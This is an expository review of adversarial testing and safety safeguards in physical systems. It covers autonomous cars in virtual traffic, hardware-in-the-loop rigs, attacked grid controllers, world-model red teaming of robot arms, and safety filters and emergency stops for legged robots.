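In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a real car among virtual ones. The car, a Lincoln MKZ with open-source self-driving software, drove on a highway test track and an urban one. A traffic simulator tracked its movements and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The car responded to them as if they were on the road, and it crashed only with virtual vehicles during the tests.

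The virtual drivers had learned in simulated copies of the two tracks. They mostly drove as people do, but a neural network decided when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Because almost all driving is uneventful, the researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible. In a simulated comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and a network trained on every time step made no progress. The network trained on the critical moments found attacks that needed coordination. In one, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another changed lanes and caused a crash.

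An adversary that causes many crashes doesn't by itself reveal how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each crash:

> crash rate = average of [ crash × P(x) / q(x) ]

Here *crash* is 1 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of that sequence of events in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the adversarial traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters, and the adversary makes it happen once in 10. If the car crashes in half of these cut-ins, the testers see a crash in one in 20 encounters. Each crash has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate is one in 20,000, which is the correct rate for ordinary traffic.

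In simulation, the adversary raised the raw crash rate about 20,000-fold, but the weighted estimate still agreed with the ordinary rate. On the real tracks, the estimate reached a precision of about 30% after 156 tests on the highway and 117 in the urban area. Reaching the same precision with ordinary traffic would have taken about 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. The calculation covers other vehicles and road shape but not conditions such as weather.

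The real car can still skid off the track or hit a barrier while avoiding a virtual vehicle. *A Curriculum Approach to Reduce the Dynamics-Related Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving* warns that reinforcement learning on real vehicles can damage them and that their sensors are expensive. In *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) use mobile robots in place of cars, which reduces the possible damage but makes the motion less like a car's.

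A virtual vehicle reflects no light or laser pulses, so software has to insert it into the car's data, and the test can't show whether the car's sensors would have detected a real vehicle in the same place. A safety driver can also hide failures. According to *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a driver typically takes control in real-world tests when the car starts to behave unsafely. This protects people, but the test then can't show whether the car would have recovered by itself.

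*VP-AutoTest* describes a platform on which the virtual traffic becomes more aggressive when the real car copes well. This is close to online adversarial training, except that its purpose is to test the car rather than train it.

Even without a learned adversary, a real car in virtual traffic can reveal faults that a simulator missed. *Closing Sim2Real Gaps* measured the time to collision, which is how long until two road users would collide if neither changed course. In the first round, the minimum was about 0.01 seconds with virtual road users and 0.11 seconds in the real-world stage. After ten rounds of adjustments, these minimums rose to 2.6 and 2.4 seconds. The real car also accelerated and steered more harshly than the engineers had noticed in simulation.

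A successor to Feng and colleagues' work uses dangerous encounters to train the car's own software. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on simulated crashes and near misses improved safety performance by 90% in tests at the urban track, though the announcement doesn't define the measure. Near misses occur about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulation, and they show how a crash was avoided. Henry Liu, who leads the test facility, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training fixes one weakness and another appears.

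If near misses are as informative on real machines, a trainer could reward the adversary for causing them instead of failures. Laux and colleagues already rewarded their simulated adversary for difficult positions rather than collisions. Rewarding near misses would reduce the number of crashes but not rule them out, because an adversary aiming for a near miss may misjudge it.

### Real control equipment with a simulated plant

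Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real control equipment to a simulated plant. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* explains that, for a car, the rig includes the real electronic control units, with their limits on memory, computing power and response time. Software simulates the car's motion. Such a rig would expose a delay in a control unit, but it would miss a delay in the motor unless the model included it.

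An adversary can wreck the simulated plant repeatedly without damaging a real one. The control equipment is still at risk, for example if the rig sends the wrong voltage to one of its inputs. Some rigs for power systems also include real inverters or motors, which carry real current and can overheat. *A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems* combines hardware-in-the-loop with fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults to test how the software responds.

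The main drawback for training is speed. Real control equipment runs on its own clock, so the simulated plant has to run in real time. An inverter controller that acts 10,000 times a second takes a million actions in 100 seconds, while a building controller that acts once an hour would need 114 years. For slow plants, hardware-in-the-loop is therefore much more useful for testing a finished controller than for training one.

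### Why a live grid is the extreme case

A person can pick up a fallen robot and start again, but operators can't reset a live power grid or a chemical plant that way. After a blackout, they have to reconnect generators and customers in stages, and a chemical reaction that has run out of control can't be undone. These failures also affect people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. A laboratory can limit the damage from a robot by using a smaller one, but it has no control over what a city has connected to its grid.

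A small false reading can affect a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the voltage on a line is 240 volts, and an adversary makes the meter show 225. A controller that restores the reading to 240 raises the real voltage to 255 for every home on the line. That exceeds an upper limit of 253 volts (10% above a nominal 230). Amiri warns in *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that false voltage readings could set off a chain of control actions that ends in a blackout.

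Protective equipment doesn't remove this problem. When a grid's frequency drops too far, for example, automatic load shedding disconnects non-essential users to keep the rest of the grid running. An attack during training could therefore cut off customers even if the equipment all worked as designed.

Amiri trained controllers for voltage control and lane keeping on benchmarks, not on a live grid or a moving car. The method gives safety violations their own limit:

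> max over μ, min over ν, of E[ Σ reward ], with E[ Σ violations ] ≤ C for every permitted ν

As before, μ is the controller's policy, ν is the adversary's, and C is the largest acceptable total of violations. Without the separate limit, a controller could earn a high worst-case reward by saving energy while occasionally letting the voltage go too high. Training penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty as the controller and adversary learn. The adversary has a memory, so it can coordinate its attacks over time, but its false readings must be ones the sensors could physically produce.

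Under the strongest attacks, this method achieved up to 35% more reward and over 80% fewer safety violations than the methods Amiri compared it with, with only a small loss of ordinary performance. That is a large improvement on a benchmark, but a relative figure doesn't show whether a controller is safe enough for a grid. Nine violations instead of 50 would be a reduction of over 80%, but any of the nine could be serious.

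In *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024), adversarial training also reduced the effect of attacks on simulated controllers that set how much a building's battery charges or discharges each hour. One version of the controller reads 31 values, including the time, the weather and the state of the building. The adversary falsified these readings, and the adversary and controller took turns learning. Some controller designs were far more robust than others. Small attacks could be difficult to detect, and one that made the batteries in many buildings charge at once could strain the grid.

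An attacker may not need to see the sensor readings. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to alter a simulated robot's commands and steer it to the wrong destination. In one task, an adversary that saw only the commands and the distance to its own target succeeded about 11 times per episode. One that also saw the robot's sensor readings succeeded about 6 times, perhaps because the extra information made learning harder. Adversarial training halved the number of successful attacks, which would still leave far too many for a power grid.

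### Predicting failures without running the robot

Some methods look for a policy's failures without moving a robot at all. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested one on a robot arm that used cameras to grasp objects. It works in four steps:

1. Collect camera images from the start of ordinary trials.
2. Use an image-editing model to change one condition, such as the lighting, the colour of the table or its height.
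3. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of familiar images.
4. Count the images whose distance exceeds a threshold, and predict that

> success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

The researchers set the threshold from the policy's success rate under ordinary conditions. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary images. This assumes that a policy fails on unfamiliar inputs, which is plausible but not always true.

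Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials of two policies under twelve changed conditions. The predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. Each measured rate came from only about 20 trials, so chance alone could produce an average difference of about 0.09. The predictions for the first policy were about as accurate as the experiment could show, while those for the second were clearly worse. The rank correlations between predicted and real difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

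Some of the failures would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The researchers then collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. Retraining on these demonstrations raised its success rate in those conditions two- to sevenfold. The robot could thus learn from correct examples in hard conditions, without an adversary first making it fail there.

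However, the method can find only weaknesses that are visible in an image. It would miss an object that looked normal but weighed twice as much, and it can't predict how a robot would respond to a push. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches instead for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail badly.

Learned video models, a form of world model, can predict what happens after the first image. A world model is a network that predicts how the surroundings will change in response to an action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting Google's Veo video generator to a two-armed robot. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the resulting camera views, and the policy responds to those views, so errors can build up as they do when the policy controls a real robot.

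In a comparison with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy, the model ranked the versions accurately in familiar scenes but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. For the best version, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across different kinds of changed scene.

The researchers also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the team recreated these scenes with props. These examples show that the model can reveal real hazards, but not what share it would miss. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere during contact, and each simulated trial lasted only eight seconds.

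*RoboWorld* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Its world model scored eight policies, and the results had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. This took 100 hours of graphics processor time. Predicted success rates can still be wrong when the correlation is high. If three policies succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time on real robots and a model predicts 45%, 30% and 15%, the correlation is 1. Those predictions are good enough for choosing the best policy but not for deciding whether it is safe.

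The agreement also may not extend to policies trained against attacks. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a world model tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the model. Adversarial training inside the world model could make a policy more likely to do either.

False alarms are much easier to correct than missed dangers. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 scenes are dangerous, and the model flags 40 of them along with 30 harmless ones. Testers can recreate all 70 with props and discard the false alarms, but the other 10 dangerous scenes are among the 930 that nobody plans to check. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action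 appear certified.

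## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost the training?

A robot arm can catch a falling humanoid, lift it and set it down for another attempt, so that nobody has to approach it. Hu and colleagues built such a rig for their small humanoid and measured how different kinds of support affected its learning. The robot walked worse when the support was too stiff or when there was too much of it. Limits on force, torque and commands also have drawbacks for training.

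### An arm that holds, catches and resets

The humanoid weighs 3.4 kg and stands 0.56 m tall. Four elastic ropes run from its shoulders to the end of an industrial arm, where a sensor measures force and torque. The robot walks on a treadmill, which keeps it within reach. A small computer reads the sensor and controls the arm and the treadmill.

Elastic ropes catch a falling robot more gently. Suppose the robot drops 10 cm before the rope tightens. If the rope then stretches 10 cm, like a spring, the peak force is four times the robot's weight. If it stretches only 1 cm, the peak force is 22 times the weight.

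A training session with the rig goes like this:

1. The arm keeps the robot upright but yields to its horizontal movements.
2. Over 50,000 control steps, the arm sinks by 2 cm, so the ropes carry less and less weight.
3. If the torso tips beyond a set angle, or the sensor registers a large horizontal force, the system stops the trial.
4. The arm lifts the robot, and the next trial begins.

The treadmill adjusts its speed to how the robot leans and pulls on the ropes, up to a safety limit of 0.24 metres per second. Training uses the treadmill's speed as the robot's own, and the reward depends on how close that speed is to a target.

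The policy, which was trained in simulation, walked about twice as fast as before after 20 minutes of training on the real robot. The learner left the policy's network unchanged and adjusted only a list of input numbers that describes the physical conditions. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead, its reward rose at first and then quickly collapsed. Restricting what the learner can change therefore protected the robot's existing skill, much as slow policy updates did for As and colleagues. However, the robot can learn only behaviour that the frozen network can already produce.

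### Support that spoils the training

Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of support, with three training runs for each. They then tested every policy with the treadmill at 0.15 metres per second.

| Support during training | Torso lean in the test (radians) | Vertical force on the arm in the test (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the real robot | 0.064 | 3.65 |
| Yielding arm, gradually lowered | 0.053 | 0.95 |
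| Yielding arm, always high | 0.126 | 2.40 |
| Yielding arm, always low | 0.112 | 3.24 |
| Arm fixed horizontally, gradually lowered | 0.156 | 2.30 |

The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so the ropes supported only about 3% of its weight after it trained with the gradually lowered arm.

The fixed arm often dragged the robot back as it tried to walk. With the arm always high, the reward climbed very quickly because the robot was using the ropes, then collapsed when the arm came down by only 2 cm for the test. With the arm always low, the robot fell often at the start, and the poor data slowed its learning. All three kinds of support left the robot leaning more than it had before any real training.

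### Helping and perturbing

In a second task, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned from scratch to swing by moving its legs. The arm moved up to 5 cm to either side of its resting position, either with the swing to help it or against the swing to perturb it. The humanoid learned better with either kind of movement than with a fixed arm, and it learned best with help. Hu and colleagues explain that help lets the critic learn early which states are good.

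The arm helped the robot during three fifths of each data-collection period but perturbed it during only one fifth, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the robot learns more from help than from the same amount of opposition. The perturbation also followed a fixed rule, and a hanging robot can't fall over. Hu and colleagues describe no perturbations in the walking task, so the rig has not yet been tested on catching a walking robot that an adversary is trying to topple.

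The arm can carry 5 kg, far too little for a full-sized humanoid. Hu and colleagues suggest a larger industrial arm or a bridge crane with a force sensor. In the rope example, catching a 35 kg humanoid as the rope stretched 10 cm would put a peak load of about 1,370 newtons on the crane. If its controller failed, a machine that strong could also injure people or crush the robot.

### Attack budgets that grow

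Baxter's adversary had a fixed set of moves, but a trainer can also start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the controller improves.

A cap on force is not enough by itself, because the adversary can push at the cap for as long as it likes. If nothing resists, a 20-newton push that lasts a tenth of a second changes the speed of a 35 kg robot by 0.06 metres per second. The same push held for two seconds changes it by 1.1. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, therefore limit the total effort:

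> A(t) = ∫ ℓ(w) dt, with A(t) < D

Here w is the disturbance, ℓ(w) is the effort it uses per second and D is the total effort budget. If ℓ is the size of the force, the budget limits force multiplied by time. If ℓ is the square of the disturbance, the budget limits what engineers call the disturbance's energy. The budget alone would still allow a brief but enormous blow, so a real machine also needs a cap on force.

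A laboratory could choose the starting values by first measuring what the robot can withstand. In *SAC-Loco* (2025), a person pulled a four-legged robot by a rope until it failed, while a gauge recorded the peak force. This measurement meant making the robot fail five times with each controller the researchers compared.

The trainer could then raise the cap on the adversary's force in stages. Suppose the cap starts at 10 newtons and rises by 10% after each block of 100 trials with at most two falls. Reaching 50 newtons takes 17 increases. If every block has two falls, the robot falls 34 times in 1,700 trials. A full-strength adversary that topples it in 20% of trials would cause 340 falls over the same number of trials.

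Some increases in the budget will come too early, because a controller with a true fall rate of 5% still has a 12% chance of passing a block of trials. The trainer must also be able to lower the budget, because a learning update can leave the controller able to withstand only weaker attacks.

Training may not need to include the largest force expected in use. *MAGICS* (2024) describes a control policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, trained with simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. On the real robot, the policy withstood 25 seconds of tugging by a person, with a peak above 120 newtons. This is a single demonstration, and a person pulling a rope is a weaker opponent than an adversary that has learned when to pull.

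### Torque limits that follow the failure rate

The torque limit that Held and colleagues put on their robot arm depends on the share of time steps on which the robot breaks its safety rule:

> T = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

T is the new torque limit, D is the acceptable expected damage and p is the share of violations in the latest trials. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are estimates of how much the new torque limit and the latest policy update, respectively, could raise that share. The method assumes that possible damage grows in proportion to torque. For example, if D is 0.5, p is 0.15 and each Δ is 0.05, the limit is 2 newton-metres. If p rises to 0.40, the limit drops to 1 newton-metre.

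In simulation, leaving out either Δ allowed the expected damage to exceed its limit. A real PR2 robot then learned to swirl a full cup of almonds. In five repetitions, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over 8.3 minutes with torque limits, compared with 18.2 without them.

This protection slows training because the limit can rise by at most 5% per round. In the simulated test, the limit started at 0.1 newton-metres and could reach 3, which takes at least 70 rounds. Each round contained 50 seconds of motion, so a real robot would have to move for nearly an hour before it could use its full permitted strength.

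Friction weakened the protection on the real robot, a PR2. The method is meant to start with a torque limit low enough to keep expected damage acceptable even if every step breaks the rule. With the acceptable expected damage, D, set at 1.3, the limit had to be below 1.3 newton-metres, but the PR2 needed 1.8 to overcome its friction. At that starting limit, expected damage was acceptable only if no more than 72% of steps broke the rule.

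An adversary that learns between rounds would need a third Δ, because the latest trials measure only what the previous adversary could do. For a robot that has to balance, it would make more sense to apply the same rule to the adversary's force. A rise in falls would then weaken the attack rather than the motors the robot needs to catch itself.

### A filter with room for a push

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each proposed command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. A filter that allows for an attack accepts a command u only if

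> min over ‖w‖ ≤ W of ḣ(x, u, w) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes in state x, w is the disturbance, and W is the largest disturbance the filter allows for. The constant α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge, and the permitted speed decreases as the robot gets closer.

Suppose h is a robot's distance from a line on the floor, α is 2 per second, and a push can add 0.3 metres per second towards the line. The robot's own speed towards the line must then be at most 2h − 0.3.

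| Distance from the line | Speed limit without the push term | Speed limit with the push term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.3 m/s | 0 |
| 0.05 m | 0.1 m/s | −0.2 m/s (back away) |

If the policy commands 0.9 metres per second when the robot is half a metre from the line, the first filter leaves the command unchanged and the second reduces it to 0.7. Under a constant push, the first filter could let the robot drift 15 cm past the line before its correction balanced the push. The second would stop it at the line. But the second filter also keeps the robot out of the last 15 cm before the line when nobody is pushing.

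*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters on a real Go2 robot, which had to walk along a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp without leaving a corridor one metre wide. The robot consistently slid out with a filter that assumed no disturbance. It succeeded in four of five runs with a filter that estimated the disturbance from 5,000 recorded steps on the course.

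The guarantee covers each step with a chosen probability, so the risk accumulates over a run. If each step is at least 90% likely to be safe, the guaranteed probability that all 20 steps are safe is only 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In simulation, far fewer runs failed than this bound allows. However, the ramp did not adapt to the robot, whereas a learning adversary would look for disturbances that are rare or absent in the recordings.

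Allowing for larger pushes makes a filter more cautious. In a simulated crowd, So and colleagues found that a filter with a small W didn't protect the robot well enough, while one with a large W kept it from making progress. Their alternative estimates the least total effort an adversary would need to cause a failure if a fixed fallback policy took over. The fallback takes control when that estimate falls to the budget D. This method lets a robot pass close to a box if its direction of travel makes it hard to push into the box.

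The filter was tested on a real Go2 that walked between four points while a small drone made random turns towards it. The filter gave better safety and progress than those it was compared with. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that it has the exact value of the required effort, but it uses a learned estimate.

A filter that works perfectly prevents the failures that the adversary is rewarded for causing. The adversary then has nothing to learn from, and the controller never trains in conditions beyond the filter's limit. The trainer could instead reward the adversary for forcing the filter to make large corrections, which would expose weaknesses without requiring the robot to fall.

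### When the attack reaches the filter

A filter is only as reliable as the information it receives. If the robot in the example is half a metre from the line but a falsified sensor reading puts it one metre away, the filter allows a speed of 1.7 metres per second instead of 0.7.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, addressed this problem on a drone with two sources for each position and velocity reading. Their filter works in three steps:

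1. It assumes that an attacker controls up to a set number of sensors, without knowing which ones.
2. It works out every state that would fit the recent commands and the remaining readings, allowing for ordinary noise.
3. It permits only commands that are safe in all of those states.

If distances of 0.5 and 1 metre are both plausible, the filter applies the stricter limit of 0.7 metres per second. In hardware tests under a sensor attack, the drone behaved unsafely without the filter and stayed safe with it.

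The attacker can still interfere with the task. A false distance of 0.05 metres would make the robot in the example back away from a line that is far from it. If no command is safe in every plausible state, Tan and colleagues' drone receives a zero-velocity command. A drone can hover, but a walking robot can't safely freeze mid-stride.

In deliberate training, the trainer can avoid much of this drawback by giving the filter unaltered readings, as with the reward. If the adversary changes commands, the filter should run after the adversary so that it checks the commands the motors will receive. Neither precaution helps against a physical push, which the filter has to account for in its worst-case term.

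### Policies that lean on protection

A policy can come to depend on a filter, just as the robot that trained with the arm always high learned to use the ropes. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
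|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with a filter throughout did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without one. Nothing in its training discouraged unsafe commands, because the filter corrected them without penalising the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) calls the underlying problem "policy–filter mismatch", meaning that the robot carries out a different command from the one its policy proposed. If the filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.9 metres per second to 0.7 but the learner records 0.9, the critic learns that 0.9 is safe.

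Yang and colleagues address this with a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, so the policy learns to propose commands that the filter doesn't need to change. In the final test, the penalty alone worked almost as well as the penalty and filter together, so most of the lasting improvement came from the penalty. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training, which would matter much more on real hardware.

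The paper also describes a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, trained in simulation with the filter and penalty and then run without the filter. The real robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to move toward them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high. These demonstrations did not include an adversary, and the paper gives no success rates for them.

The other remedy is to keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained a filter against a simulated adversary, then trained policies with that filter in place for a game in which a Go2 tries to run past an opponent. In one simulated version, the robot trained this way won 77.5% of its games. The best policy trained without a filter won 68.1%, but only 46.0% when the researchers added the filter for the test. The share of games without violations hardly changed, going from 69.7% to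 69.1%. Adding a filter only after training can therefore make a policy win less often without making it safer.

On a real field, the filtered robot played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a person. It achieved its aim in 14 rounds, seven in each role, and broke a safety rule in three, for example by falling or colliding with the person. The best robot without a filter achieved its aim in 11 rounds and broke a rule in six. The difference is too small to be conclusive, and the test didn't include a robot whose filter was added only after training. Even the filtered robot's 15% violation rate would be high for a heavy machine near people.

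### When no safe command is left

Some filters hand control to a recovery policy, whose only task is to get the robot out of danger. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (2024), a four-legged robot uses an agile walking policy until its safety is at risk. A recovery policy then takes over and follows speed commands from the filter.

Avoiding danger can conflict with finishing a movement. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a Go2 robot that had to jump a 25 cm gap. In simulation, with an adversary applying forces of up to 30 newtons, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also accounted for crossing, landing and staying upright succeeded much more often. The real robot made the jump with this second filter, but the published account of that test includes no pushes.

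If a robot can't avoid a fall, a recovery policy can still influence where it lands. In *FAITH* (2026), researchers pushed a G1 humanoid near boxes that represented an area to protect. It regained its balance after a light push without touching the boxes, and when pushed harder, it fell away from them onto its legs and torso. This could protect a bystander, but the robot still takes the impact. The demonstration did not include statistics on safety or harm.

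Recovery policies also limit the experience the learner gets. If one takes over whenever the robot begins to topple, the data contain the recovery policy's response to the stumble instead of the response of the policy in training. Some learners can use such data, but only if the records identify which policy chose each command.

### Stops that don't depend on the policy

An emergency stop should still work when the policy, the filter and the adversary's software have all failed, so it needs its own sensor and threshold and a direct way to end the attack.

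Hu and colleagues' rig partly meets this standard. The torso angle comes from the humanoid and reaches the small computer by Wi-Fi, so a false orientation signal or a lost connection could hide a fall. The force reading comes by cable from a sensor on the arm, so it would still show the robot pulling sideways on the ropes. A robot that collapsed straight down might not trigger the force threshold, which applies only to horizontal forces. The small computer also controls the arm, so a crash could disable the support and both triggers.

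The threshold has to leave time for recovery. In the earlier one-variable loop, the motor reached its limit at step 19 of the attack. A stop set at twice the starting deviation would switch off the adversary at step 15, while the motor could still deliver the needed correction, and the deviation would shrink. But the controller would not practice recovering from larger deviations that were still recoverable.

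Ending the attack and stopping the robot should be separate actions. Software can cut off an adversary's signal within one control step, and a motor that attacks by pulling a rope can release it. But a balancing robot's own motors should keep running until its support ropes have taken its weight. None of these hardware studies reports how often its emergency stop failed, so there is no measured failure rate for planning a more dangerous experiment.
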